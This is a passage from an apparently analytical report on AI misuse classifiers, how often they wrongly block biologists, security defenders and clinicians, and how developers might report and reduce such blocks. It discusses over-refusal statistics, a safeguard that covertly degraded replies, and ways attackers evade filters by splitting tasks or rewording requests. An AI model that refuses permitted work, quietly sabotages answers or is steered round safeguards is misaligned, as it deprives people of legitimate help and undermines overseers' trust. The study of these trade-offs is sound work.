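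The rise came mainly from Anthropic wanting to block more, so it doesn't mean that the technology had got worse. Anthropic's earlier classifiers covered what it calls "a narrow selection of bioweapons-related queries", while Fable 5's covered most of biology and chemistry and a large part of cybersecurity. The low rates for the earlier classifiers are therefore poor evidence about what a biologist would experience on Fable 5, even though the newer classifiers use a similar design.

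The first classifiers blocked an extra 3.4% of real chemistry queries, but this figure is also a poor guide to how often professional chemists are blocked. Many of the people asking were presumably students. For a working chemist using Fable 5 in June, the rate was probably far higher, because most chemistry requests fell back.

OpenAI's prediction about rerouting in Codex contains no number, so an analyst can't use it to calculate even an upper limit for security professionals.

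### Complaints from security professionals

Complaints about Fable 5 began the day it launched. CSO Online's *Anthropic releases Mythos-class Fable 5 model with safeguards for cyber risks* (2026) reported that Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, had seen the model reroute routine defensive tasks.

SecurityBrief, a trade news site, quoted a practitioner whose team had tested Fable 5 and found that legitimate security prompts triggered the safeguards far more often than the team had expected from Anthropic's 5% figure. In its tests, mentions of CVEs (public reference numbers for known software flaws) frequently caused a fallback to Opus 4.8, as did impact analysis (working out what a flaw could affect).

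The practitioner described Anthropic's 5% figure as a false-positive rate, but it was an upper limit on the share of all users' sessions that were flagged. The team's experience is therefore compatible with it.

The complaint is still useful because it shows what kind of request was blocked. Anthropic's published list places in the benign tier questions about historical vulnerabilities and fixes for vulnerabilities already identified. If a defender asked what a well-known CVE affects and the model fell back, the block was very likely a false positive. If a penetration tester asked for a working exploit, the block would be intended, and the complaint would be about the policy.

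Some users responded by looking for alternatives. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that customers wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. His account is not neutral, because his business benefits when customers use several models, but it fits what other blocked users have done.

### Complaints from AI researchers

AI researchers had a different complaint. At launch, Fable 5 had a safeguard against using the model to speed up development of rival frontier models, for example through work on training infrastructure or AI chip design. Unlike the cyber and biology safeguards, it took effect without any notice to the user. Willison (2026), a software developer who reviewed the model on a personal blog, objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow down research.

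Anthropic kept the restriction but almost immediately changed the policy so that users could see when it applied. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported the change on June 10, after researchers and developers had accused the company of "secret sabotage". The next day, Anthropic revised its system card to describe a safeguard that falls back to an Opus model, as the other safeguards do.

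Anthropic expected the original safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, according to an estimate that Willison quotes. The estimate is unusually informative because most of the company's other figures for Fable 5 give only an average, without showing how concentrated the effects are.

With both numbers, we can estimate the burden on the organisations affected. If all the affected traffic came from 0.1% of organisations, and these sent an average amount of traffic each, the safeguard would have touched 30% of their requests:

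0.03% ÷ 0.1% = 30%

That is a thousand times the average rate of 0.03%. Frontier AI developers probably send more traffic than the average organisation, which would lower the share. If they sent ten times as much, it would be 3%. Either figure gives a much better idea than the average rate does of what an AI researcher might have faced. Anthropic could state the same two numbers for biology or cybersecurity without identifying anyone's profession.

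The episode also shows that complaints depend on what users can see. A researcher who got a deliberately weakened answer would probably have blamed the model or the prompt. The protests followed Anthropic's disclosure of the policy, so we can't infer from them how many people it had affected.

### What a complaint can prove

A complaint that includes the exact request, the date and the fallback notice proves that the classifier blocked that request at that time. This disproves any claim that the system never blocks such work, and it gives the developer a case to investigate. Other people can send the same request to see whether the block recurs.

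Users' complaints can't establish a rate, mainly because few people report the requests that went through. Suppose a practitioner's team had recorded every legitimate prompt it sent, and the safeguards had blocked 6 of 20. The 95% Wilson interval would run from about 15% to 52%, so even this small log would be good evidence that the rate for such prompts was well above 5%. A list of only the six blocked prompts would be consistent with a true rate of 60% or 0.6%. To learn about a whole profession, a researcher would also have to choose participants without regard to whether they had complained. A survey that recruited security staff through a forum thread about refusals would mostly find people who had been refused.

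The number of complaints is an even worse guide to which group is most affected. Two hundred complaints could come from 20% of 1,000 blocked users or from 1% of 20,000. Security professionals and AI researchers are likely to recognise a classifier at work, and many of them have blogs, large followings or contacts in the technology press. A doctor who sees a notice that the model has switched may read the weaker answer and move on to the next patient. Yet one of the highest refusal rates anyone measured on Fable 5 was for doctors' work. It refused 99.4% of rare-disease cases in the July test.

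## Reporting blocked requests by professional group

Complaints can't show how often a classifier blocks a profession's legitimate work, and outside tests give only a rough idea. The developer has the records, but no AI company yet publishes a full set of these rates by profession. Other fields have had longer to work out what to report. Since 1998, for example, the US Food and Drug Administration has required drug companies to break down clinical trial results by age, race and gender.

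### Proposals from machine learning

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that developers release a one- or two-page model card with each model. The card gives test results for each relevant group and for combinations of groups, such as older men. For a classifier, it also gives the decision threshold, confidence intervals and four error rates, including the false-positive rate and the share of true cases missed.

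One of their examples, Perspective API, is similar to a misuse classifier. It is a tool from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores online comments for toxicity. Its first version did badly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", probably because those words so often appear in abuse. Security defenders have the same problem when they use the word "exploit". The card compares the first and fifth versions and shows that the fifth treats the terms much more evenly. A single average for either version could have hidden both the problem and the improvement.

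*Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* recommends reporting errors instead of successes, because readers barely notice differences between numbers close to 100. A drop from 98% to 96% in the share of legitimate requests that a model answers looks trivial, but it doubles the share blocked, from 2% to 4%. Publishing each group's rate also lets readers work out the absolute gap and the ratio between groups.

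Of these proposals, the "Fairness Cards" in *Position* (2026), a paper on testing generative models for fairness, come closest to what blocked professionals need. The cards require results by group, treat refusals and loss of access as outcomes in their own right, and date each test so that readers can compare versions. However, all of these proposals are voluntary.

### What platforms report under EU law

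The EU's Digital Services Act, which is binding, requires online platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation (Article 15). The largest platforms must break these down by official EU language (Article 42). Speakers of a less widely used language are in a similar position to members of a small profession, since a classifier can do badly on their posts without much affecting the average.

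In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) checked the first reports to use a common EU template. The reports cover eight platforms in the second half of 2025, and the table shows five of them.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Broken down by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | All 24 official languages |
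| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Country |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | Country |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 7 languages |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | Country |

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is almost useless here. If YouTube's three figures describe the same content, about 1.08% of it broke the rules, and the system missed nearly all of those violations. A system that removed nothing would also have been 98.92% accurate. A misuse classifier that blocked nothing would likewise be highly accurate, because misuse is rare.

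Precision is more informative, but it doesn't measure how often the platform removes Estonian speakers' legitimate posts. That would require a false-positive rate. The template includes accuracy, precision and recall.

The breakdowns are also patchy. Only Facebook and Instagram covered every official language, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Snapchat said it does not generally track the language of content, so it used countries as a proxy. An AI developer that doesn't know its users' professions might similarly use the topics of their requests, but rates by topic can be very different from rates by profession.

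The European Commission is more positive about the template and says it makes the volume of moderation decisions easy to compare across platforms. Trujillo and colleagues' results give reason for caution. YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions on its own initiative against user content that broke its terms, but the EU's public database, which is supposed to record the same actions, contained about 170,000.

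Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, identify two gaps in the law. They work for Meta, which has to comply with it. First, the law does not define accuracy. A platform can have staff re-review a random sample of decisions, or it can count every decision that nobody successfully appealed as correct, in which case it could raise its reported accuracy by granting fewer appeals. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) had already proposed estimating precision and recall from random samples. Second, platforms must disclose results but do not have to set a target beforehand, so no result can count as a failure.

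### Rules and guidance for AI developers

The EU has a voluntary code of practice to help developers of general-purpose AI comply with its AI Act. Companies that sign the code's chapter on severe risks, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, must test whether their safeguards withstand jailbreaks and describe the safeguards' limitations to the EU's AI Office. The chapter does not call for a false-positive figure. An introductory clause encourages methods that reduce biological risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities", but no measure requires companies to show they have done this.

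Companies must give the AI Office a list of the topics on which they intend a model to refuse. This list would still be useful, because without it nobody outside the company can separate false positives from intended blocks. However, the public gets only a summary of the company's report, and the company can remove details whose disclosure would weaken its safeguards.

In the United States, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guide, recommends weighing the costs and benefits of planned safeguards in numbers as well as words. Blocked legitimate work is clearly one of those costs, but the guide's advice on planning safeguards and testing them against attackers does not call for a false-positive rate.

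The most explicit request comes from GovAI, a research organisation, whose *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that companies report results on shared benchmarks, with breakdowns by category of biological risk and false-positive rates on benign prompts. These results would show whether a classifier handles virology worse than toxicology, but not how often it blocks a working virologist.

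### A proposed report

The tables below show what a developer could publish with each new version of a classifier. The entries are invented and describe the platform from the earlier examples, after its update. In the last column, "evidence" means earlier results show how misleading the report could be without that row, "theorem" means the row follows from the mathematics of error rates, and "judgment" means a reasonable developer might choose differently.

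The first table covers the whole platform.

| What to report | Invented entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Version and dates | Version 3.2, September | Evidence |
| Unit | A session, blocked if the classifier refuses or reroutes anything in it | Evidence |
| Denominator | Legitimate sessions, sampled at one per user | Evidence |
| How the developer identified groups | Occupation stated at sign-up | Evidence |
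| How it judged legitimacy | Three specialists per session, who all agreed on 84% | Evidence |
| Average block rate | 1.9% | Evidence |
| Recall | 95% of 500 test attacks, the same as version 3.1 | Theorem |
| Target, fixed in advance | False positives in at most 3% of each group's sessions | Judgment |

The second gives results by profession.

| What to report | Biologists | Defenders | Clinicians | Basis |
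|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate sessions sampled | 400 | 400 | 400 | Evidence |
| Block rate on legitimate work | 90% | 40% | 2% | Evidence |
| 95% interval | 87% to 93% | 35% to 45% | 1.0% to 3.9% | Evidence |
| Part from false positives | 5% | 16.5% | 1% | Evidence |
| Part from intended blocks | 85% | 23.5% | 1% | Evidence |
| False-positive rate | 20 of 50 (40%) | 66 of 300 (22%) | 4 of 396 (1%) | Evidence |
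| Undetermined sessions | 50 (48 blocked) | 30 (24 blocked) | 5 (1 blocked) | Evidence |
| Change in block rate since version 3.1 | None | None | Down 18 points | Evidence |
| What blocked users got | 80% a weaker model, 20% a refusal | 60% a weaker model, 40% a refusal | All a weaker model | Judgment |
| Appeals in the month | 40 (10 reversed) | 120 (90 reversed) | Fewer than 10 | Judgment |

The biologists' column shows why a report needs both parts of the block rate. A developer that published only the false positives could truthfully say that it wrongly blocks 5% of biologists' sessions, while leaving out the other 85% that its policy blocks. The false-positive rate shows that the classifier also handles permitted biology badly, blocking 20 of the 50 sessions that the policy allows. That rate is rough, with an interval from 28% to 54%, because the policy allows so few of the biologists'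 sessions.

The report should include recall because a developer can always block fewer requests by catching less misuse. Clinicians' block rate fell from 20% to 2% while recall stayed the same, which suggests that the classifier got better at telling their questions from dangerous ones. This evidence is limited because test attacks may differ from real ones. The EU template includes precision, but the tables omit it because misuse is too rare for reviewers to measure precision reliably.

 

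To measure the change since the previous version, the developer should run the same sessions through both, as Anthropic did when comparing Fable 5.1 with Fable 5. The undetermined sessions matter most for defenders, whose block rate could be from 39% to 43% depending on how many of those sessions were legitimate.

Whether to count a fallback to a weaker model as a block is partly a judgment call, because the weaker model may be good enough for a clinician's question but useless for a defender's. The report should at least show which users got an answer.

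### What appeals can prove

Agarwal and colleagues show that appeals can set a minimum for the number of wrongly blocked requests, even though the people who appeal are not typical. In each successful appeal, the developer accepts that the block was a mistake, so there must be at least as many mistakes as successful appeals.

On the invented platform, defenders had 2,000 sessions in the month and won appeals over 90 of them. False positives therefore affected at least 4.5% of their sessions, so the developer missed its 3% target. This conclusion would be wrong only if staff made at least a third of the reversals for reasons other than error, such as goodwill. The developer also has to match each reversal to a block from the same month, or old mistakes will inflate the count.

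The rate of successful appeals can show that a group's false positive rate is above the target, but not that it is below. Biologists won 10 appeals in 1,000 sessions, or 1%, which is below the target, but their false positive rate estimated from the sample is 5%. Most biologists who were wrongly blocked didn't appeal, and few people would use an appeals process that took more than a click or two.

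Developers also have an incentive to choose a target they can't miss. Agarwal and colleagues suggest requiring companies to publish the target they use internally and explain any changes to it.

### Objections to publishing

The most serious objection is that the figures could help attackers find the boundary between what a classifier blocks and allows. A block rate of 40% for defenders is unlikely to help them much, because it averages over many tasks and contains no information about wording. An attacker would learn more by sending requests to the model. Recall is more sensitive, because a developer that published a recall of 70% for one narrow kind of attack would show attackers where its classifier is weak. It could instead publish recall for broad areas and give the details to a regulator, much as the AI Office gets a fuller report than the public under the EU code. The test requests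 should stay private too, though this makes the results harder for others to check.

The clinicians' appeals appear as "fewer than 10" to protect privacy, because an exact count for a small group, combined with a complaint on social media, might identify someone. Hiding one number is not enough if readers can recover it by subtracting the other groups' numbers from the total. Minimum group sizes and added noise make the published figures safer, but the developer still has to create a list of who works in security or with pathogens, which would be valuable to a spy or a thief. It could label only the sampled users and delete the labels afterwards. It could also ask for their consent, though the sample would then be less representative.

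Developers might also tune their classifiers to the groups in the report, which is partly the purpose of reporting. Perspective API's improvement on sentences about gay people was presumably welcome, but Mitchell and colleagues caution that the test used artificial sentences and covered only a small set of comments. A misuse classifier could improve for "biologists" while still blocking veterinary toxicologists, whom the report doesn't list. Testing a few unannounced groups would reduce the incentive to tune only for the listed ones. A developer could also meet its target by redefining a group to exclude the people it blocks most. Fixing the definitions in advance would prevent this.

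Cost is a weaker objection for a large company. The invented report required specialists to read about 1,300 sessions. If three people each spent ten minutes on every session, the reading would take about 650 hours in total. Later versions would cost less because the developer could reuse many of the labels, although it would need some new sessions to keep up with changes in people's work. For a small developer, or for dozens of professions in every language, the cost could be prohibitive. Agarwal and colleagues propose requiring targets only where there is enough traffic to make the check informative, and publishing the share of groups covered.

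The last objection is that figures from different companies won't be comparable, and the EU's experience largely supports this. Even with identical definitions, one company's "biologists" might be mostly students and another's mostly virologists. GovAI's shared benchmarks would solve this part of the problem, because every company would face the same prompts. But they can't replace rates from real traffic, which show how much work people are losing. A developer should publish both, using the benchmark to compare itself with competitors and its own traffic to compare itself with its earlier versions.

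### Audits by an outside body

A report like this is reliable only if the company that fills it in is honest, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in model cards. Zornetta (2026) notes that critics have long seen platforms' transparency reports as closer to public relations than to accountability, and examines the EU's main response, the independent audits required by Article 37 of the Digital Services Act.

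Outsiders can sometimes check a company's reporting by comparing its records with each other. *From Reports to Reality* (2025) does this for Instagram and treats inconsistencies as possible signs of misreporting. The gap in YouTube's figures was found the same way, which was possible because the law requires platforms to report their actions twice. AI developers publish no record of individual blocks, so outsiders have nothing to compare with a published rate.

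Some evidence suggests that internal review is not enough. Agarwal and colleagues describe a study of the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which randomly chose 5–10% of its draft decisions for an extra quality check. The check had no appreciable effect on how often cases were later sent back on appeal. They also cite figures showing that, in the first half of 2025, the independent bodies that settle disputes between EU users and platforms overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. People choose which disputes to bring, so the share of all moderation decisions that are wrong could be far lower, but a company's confidence in its own decisions is not a substitute for outside review.

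*Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* notes that outside evaluators tend to be more credible but usually have fewer resources, and often can only send inputs to a system and observe its outputs. An auditor of a misuse classifier would need more access than that. The auditor should draw its own sample from the developer's logs, have specialists label the sessions without knowing which ones were blocked, choose the unannounced groups itself, and recheck some of the successful appeals.

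The EU code already provides for part of this access. Companies that sign it agree to give some independent evaluators free use of both the model on the market and the version with the fewest safeguards. An evaluator could run the same legitimate biology tasks on both and measure how much the safeguards hinder a biologist. But the code grants this access for studying severe risks, so regulators or the companies would have to extend it to studies of over-refusal.

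The auditor's specialists would also need to judge legitimacy by their own profession's standards, not just by the developer's policy. Otherwise, they could not assess whether the 85% of biologists' sessions blocked on purpose were legitimate.

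## Ways to reduce the burden on professionals, and what each costs

With block rates for each profession, a developer can see how much legitimate work its classifier stops. To decide whether that is too much, the developer has to compare the burden those blocks place on professionals with the harm they prevent.

### When a block is worth its cost

The cost rule introduced earlier compares the expected loss from blocking a request, (1 − p) × C_fp, with the expected loss from answering it, p × C_miss. Here p is the probability of misuse, C_fp the cost of a wrongful block and C_miss the cost of missed misuse. Blocking is cheaper when

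p > C_fp ÷ (C_fp + C_miss)

Suppose answering a harmful request does 100,000 units of harm. If a wrong block does 1 unit of harm, the developer should block anything with more than about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being misuse. If a wrong block does 20 units, as it might for a defender in the middle of an attack, the threshold is about 1 in 5,000. On an ordinary day, the developer should therefore block a malware question that has a 1 in 20,000 chance of being misuse, but should answer it during an attack. Malicious users can also claim to be under attack, so the developer would need some evidence besides the user's word.

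C_fp should include the harm from blocks that the developer's policy intends, because the rule is meant to help choose that policy. A developer that counted only unintended blocks as false positives would assign no harm to a policy of blocking all of a virologist's work.

Developers can't apply the rule precisely, because misuse is too rare for reviewers to check whether a score separates a 1 in 100,000 chance of misuse from a 1 in 5,000 chance. The rule is more useful for deciding whether to raise or lower a threshold when one of the harms being weighed changes.

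### Estimating the two costs

Developers don't appear to publish estimates of either cost, so any figure depends on assumptions. If a block takes up 15 minutes of a security analyst's time at $80 an hour, C_fp is $20. In a live incident, there might also be a 1% chance that the delay lets the intruder do another $38,000 of damage. That adds an expected $380, for a total of $400, twenty times the ordinary cost. At $20 each, the 100,000 units in the example come to $2 million.

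If a request falls back to a weaker model, the main harm may be a worse answer. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so the gap between their scores roughly measures how much the safeguards' interventions reduce performance. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports scores of 55.8% for Fable and 60.9% for Mythos on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test. When Vals AI ran Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, 8.6% of tasks needed a fallback. If the share was similar in Anthropic's test, about six in ten fallbacks turned a success into a failure. For a task that would take a programmer two hours, the expected loss is about $95 per fallback. Chance and differences between the two tests could change this estimate a great deal.

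When an AI wrongly blocks a clinician's request, patients may bear much of the harm. A ten-minute delay in checking an antidote is usually harmless but very occasionally does serious harm, so the average harm depends on rare cases that a survey of doctors would probably miss.

Some users respond to blocks by moving to a model with weaker safeguards, as the life-science platform in Anthropic's misuse report did. If the other model is nearly as good, honest users lose little. But the developer can no longer monitor any of that traffic, including the few requests it had good reason to block.

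C_miss is much harder to estimate. Most misuse requests that get through will cause no harm, so C_miss is the damage an attack would do multiplied by the chance that this one answer causes an attack that wouldn't otherwise happen. Suppose a biological attack would do $10 trillion of damage. If that chance is 1 in a million, C_miss is $10 million, and with a C_fp of $20 the threshold is about 1 in 500,000. If the chance is 1 in a billion, C_miss is $10,000 and the threshold is about 1 in 500. Nobody knows which chance is closer to the truth. A developer that assumes the higher chance will block almost all virology, and careful estimates of the virologist's lost time will barely change that.

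However, the same reasoning applies to the benefits of research. Suppose a blocked request has a 1 in a billion chance of preventing a vaccine that would have stopped a $10 trillion pandemic. That adds $10,000 to C_fp, and even with the higher C_miss the threshold rises to about 1 in 1,000. A developer that counts remote catastrophes only when they result from answering a request will block too much. The developer might reasonably reply that a scientist can usually get the same help from colleagues or other tools, while a lone attacker can't, which would make a block far less likely to stop a vaccine.

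### Comparing the options

A developer can reduce wrongful blocks in at least six ways, but most of them leave out some of the people who are blocked most often.

| Option | Who gains most | Who is left out | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One looser threshold for all | People whose requests score just above the old threshold | Professionals whose requests score far above it | Attackers also get more answers |
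| A more precise classifier | People blocked by mistake | People blocked by policy | Little, if recall stays the same |
| Fallback in place of refusal | People for whom a weaker model is good enough | People who need the strongest model | Any help the weaker model gives attackers |
| Rules based on technical content | Defenders whose harmless requests sound alarming | Penetration testers and people with unusual tasks | Attackers can split a task into harmless-looking parts |
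| Account trust signals | Established customers | New users and people who share accounts | Attackers can build up, buy or steal trusted accounts |
| Verified access | Staff of organisations that pass the checks | People without the right employer, documents or location | Impostors, stolen accounts and dishonest insiders |

A looser threshold is the only option that helps professionals without requiring anything of them or of the technology, but it can let much more misuse through. In the earlier example of two invented groups with equal base rates, a classifier with 95% recall blocks 30% of one group's legitimate requests and 1% of the other's. If the scores follow the same bell curves as before, raising the threshold until the first group's rate falls to 10% also lowers recall to 81%, so the share of misuse that the classifier misses rises from 5% to 19%, nearly four times as much. The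 other group's rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, a larger proportional improvement for people who were rarely blocked anyway. The case for a looser threshold is strongest when attackers can easily get the same help elsewhere, because C_miss is then low.

A more precise classifier could also cut the first group's rate to 10% while keeping recall at 95%, but its AUC would have to rise from 0.94 to 0.98. Anthropic has made progress of this kind, but its *Expanding Project Glasswing* calls making cyber safeguards both strong and precise enough "a major challenge". Greater precision would not help virologists and others whose work is restricted on purpose.

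With a fallback, each wrong block hurts the user less, but this can also justify more blocking. If a fallback hurts the user a quarter as much as a refusal, C_fp drops from 1 unit to 0.25 and the threshold for blocking drops from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 400,000. Anthropic's decision to divert almost all biology requests at Fable 5's launch would have been much harder to defend if users had got no answer. If the weaker model is nearly as capable, though, the fallback prevents less harm, and the developer should raise the threshold again.

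Sending flagged requests to a fallback model does little for some professionals. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, a cybersecurity request flagged by Opus 5 or Opus 5.5 goes to Opus 4.8, whose own safeguards may block it too. If they do, the user can only edit the message and try again.

### Judging the technical content of a request

Irregular's framework is an attempt to judge a cybersecurity request by what the answer would do instead of by its topic or the user's stated purpose. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, experts wrote benign, dual-use and malicious prompts and rated them while ignoring any stated intent. They looked for pairs of prompts that seemed similar but deserved different treatment, and revised their ratings until they could tell such pairs apart. This produced five dimensions,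 which correspond roughly to the terms in the cost rule.

| Dimension | What it measures | Related term |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive Action Contribution | How much of an attack the answer would carry out | C_miss |
| Offensive Risk | How much harm that attack could do | C_miss |
| Technical Complexity | How much expertise the answer supplies | Both costs |
| Defensive Benefit | How much the answer could improve security | C_fp |
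| Expected Frequency for Legitimate Users | How often honest users make such requests | p and the total cost of blocks |

The paper illustrates the first dimension with four requests about the same private code. Checking it for syntax errors contributes nothing to an attack, and looking for common security flaws contributes a little. Writing an exploit for each flaw is a large part of the technical work. If the model also finds vulnerable targets online and runs the exploits against them, it carries out almost the entire attack.

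Harmless wording can also hide a serious risk. In one example, a user asks for routine changes to a hospital's backup power system, then asks to delay the switch to emergency power unless the user's account is still active. The experts put this request in the highest risk category because it could kill patients. A filter that looked for words like "exploit" would miss it.

A developer can turn the ratings into a policy. As an example, Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome* describes a very restrictive rule that allows a request only if its Offensive Risk is low and its Defensive Benefit is at least moderate. Irregular acknowledges that this rule would block many useful defensive requests, and also shows a more complex decision tree that uses all five ratings.

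Content rules would help defenders who are treated worse when they explain themselves, as some were in the study of competition requests. Three leading models refused one request to find stored passwords, download them and erase the logs, but complied with another that asked for the same actions after a different introduction. Under content rules, both requests would get the same response.

But these rules can't distinguish an attacker from a penetration tester, whose authorised work involves the same actions. The frequency rating may also disadvantage small specialities, because the framework adds up defensive value across all users. A request that only a few dozen people make gets little weight, however much they need an answer, so the policy has the same problem as average block rates. A developer could reduce this problem by estimating frequency within each profession.

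Irregular acknowledges two further limitations of the framework. Experts have to rate the prompts by hand until someone trains a classifier to do it, and each prompt is rated in isolation. In the GTG-1002 hacking campaign, attackers split their work into requests that looked harmless separately. A system that tracked the whole conversation would have a better chance of noticing this.

### What the developer knows about the account

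Anthropic is trying to block fewer legitimate requests in several ways, including "a range of account trust signals", but it does not list the signals. They could include the age of an account, its payment history or whether it belongs to a registered company.

A signal helps if honest users are more likely to have it than attackers. Suppose a malware question has a 1 in 20,000 chance of being misuse, and honest people who ask it are ten times as likely as attackers to have a long-standing company account. If the question comes from such an account, the chance falls to about 1 in 200,000. This is below the ordinary threshold of 1 in 100,000, so the developer can answer without asking the user to apply for anything.

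Using account history doesn't help new users or people who share accounts, and they may not know why. If past flags count against an account, the system could also penalise professionals for its own mistakes. A toxicologist whose harmless questions often trigger the classifier would get a worse record than a tax lawyer, and the classifier would then be more likely to flag the toxicologist's next question.

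### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Verified access gives the developer better evidence about who is asking. In October 2026, Anthropic introduced three tiers to its Cyber Verification Program, which previously had a single level of access. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes its general models as having "conservative cyber safeguards that block most cyber work". Anyone can still use those models for secure coding, but verification is the main route for professionals who need more. The table is based on the programme's help page, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

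| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it allows | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether vulnerabilities are real | Authorised penetration testing, developing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
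| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but reviews are taking longer | None |

All three tiers include the Mythos models. Some requests remain prohibited in every tier, including those for mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion and election interference. The programme changes only the cyber safeguards, so someone defending a vaccine company's systems could still trigger the biology safeguards. Anthropic also warns that classifiers will sometimes block work that a tier allows.

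An individual applicant needs a paid plan, a government photo ID and a description of the security work, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, a company's internal team must show evidence of an established security programme, such as a current ISO 27001 certificate or a paid bug bounty scheme at least a year old. It must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. A testing firm can qualify with an accreditation or a recent credit for finding a vulnerability. Without either, it needs at least two certified testers and a year-old business registration, so a self-employed tester could easily fail to qualify.

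The hospital analyst from the start of this account would probably qualify for Defense Access, which covers malware analysis and incident response. But even a two-day review is too slow for someone who applies after finding malware on a server. If the hospital hires an outside security firm, the firm needs separate approval to use the programme for clients. Anthropic accepts applications for services where the firm's staff operate the model and the client receives only reviewed results.

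Anthropic's help page gives no enrolment figure. The nearest figures are for Project Glasswing, a separate scheme that gave selected organisations early access to Mythos and whose members are moving into Specialized Access. It began in April 2026 with about 50 partners, and *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026) reported the planned growth. Neither figure shows how many individuals or small teams have joined the wider programme.

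Members also accept closer monitoring in exchange for access without the usual filters, according to LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Anthropic requires members, except for some exempt organisations, to let it retain their data. It plans to let eligible customers keep the data in storage they control. An organisation that handles patient records may find the current terms hard to accept.

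### Life scientists and OpenAI's programmes

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program is more restricted. It gives verified organisations access to Mythos for internal research and development, with biology safeguards designed for professionals and all other safeguards still in place. Anthropic had enrolled its first participants by late August but did not say how many. In September it limited Mythos 5.1 to a set of US organisations while it worked with the US government on wider access. In *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic now invites life-science researchers to apply.

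Cheaper access does not stop models from blocking professionals' legitimate requests. In August, Anthropic offered 10,000 free or discounted seats to academic and nonprofit scientists. Biologists and chemists who took them could still use only Opus models for professional research, because Fable continued to block it.

Access to the strongest model may matter less to professionals than what the safeguards block. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% on a protein-design test, and Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. A protein designer would therefore lose little by using Opus 5.5 instead, if its safeguards allowed the work. But because the scores are so close, loosening those safeguards for everyone could carry almost as much risk as opening up Mythos.

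OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber also relies on identity and trust. In April 2026, OpenAI planned to expand it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). OpenAI still prohibits trusted users from stealing data, creating or deploying malware, and running destructive or unauthorised tests.

Verification can make a very large difference to some work, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol on the hacking challenges described earlier. A specialised model may add much less. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% on reproducing known vulnerabilities, compared with 81.8% for ordinary GPT-5.5.

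In biology, OpenAI concedes that its standard safeguards create "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims. Approved users can get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but OpenAI asks applicants for a verifiable identity, an organisational affiliation and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. An independent biologist, even with beneficial aims, would find it hard to meet these conditions.

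### Impostors and stolen accounts

The cost rule also gives a rough test of whether a verification programme is worthwhile. Suppose a programme has 5,000 members and prevents 40 wrong blocks a month for each of them. If each block counts as 1 unit of harm, the programme prevents 200,000 units a month. With C_miss at 100,000, it is worthwhile only if it lets through fewer than two additional misuse requests a month. If all the prevented blocks would have come during live incidents and count as 20 units each, the limit rises to 40.

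A single impostor could send more than two harmful requests in an afternoon, so identity checks must be very reliable if C_miss is anywhere near this high. Document checks are probably good at stopping casual liars. They are less useful against a well-funded group that can register a company, hire certified staff and wait a year. They also can't stop a genuine professional with harmful aims.

Stolen accounts are a separate danger, because the thief gets the access that the approved user was given. If each account has a 0.1% chance of being stolen in a year, a team with 75 approved users has about a 7% chance of losing at least one. Across 1,000 such teams, thieves would take about 75 accounts a year.

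To limit theft, Anthropic requires Defense Access members to use multi-factor authentication and replace their API keys at least every seven days, so a stolen key stops working within a week. From December 15, 2026, members will need phishing-resistant authentication and won't be able to use long-lived keys. Red Team Access also requires background checks, managed network controls and organisation-owned devices. These measures probably reduce theft considerably, but they are much easier for a bank to implement than for a hospital with two IT staff.

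Monitoring gives some further protection, since the developer can withdraw access when an account behaves suspiciously. It works best against an attacker who needs many requests over several days, and may come too late to stop one who needs only a single answer.

### Who can't get verified

In cybersecurity, individuals can get Defense Access, which explicitly covers bug bounty hunters and open-source maintainers, but not Red Team Access. This puts a freelance penetration tester in a worse position than an employee who does the same job for a large firm.

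Universities can apply as organisations, but a student who wants to learn penetration testing may have no clients, certificates or past reports to show. Individual applicants also need a paid subscription. If students can't practise with the tools that professionals use, employers will have to train them later, and counts of blocked requests won't include the cost of that training.

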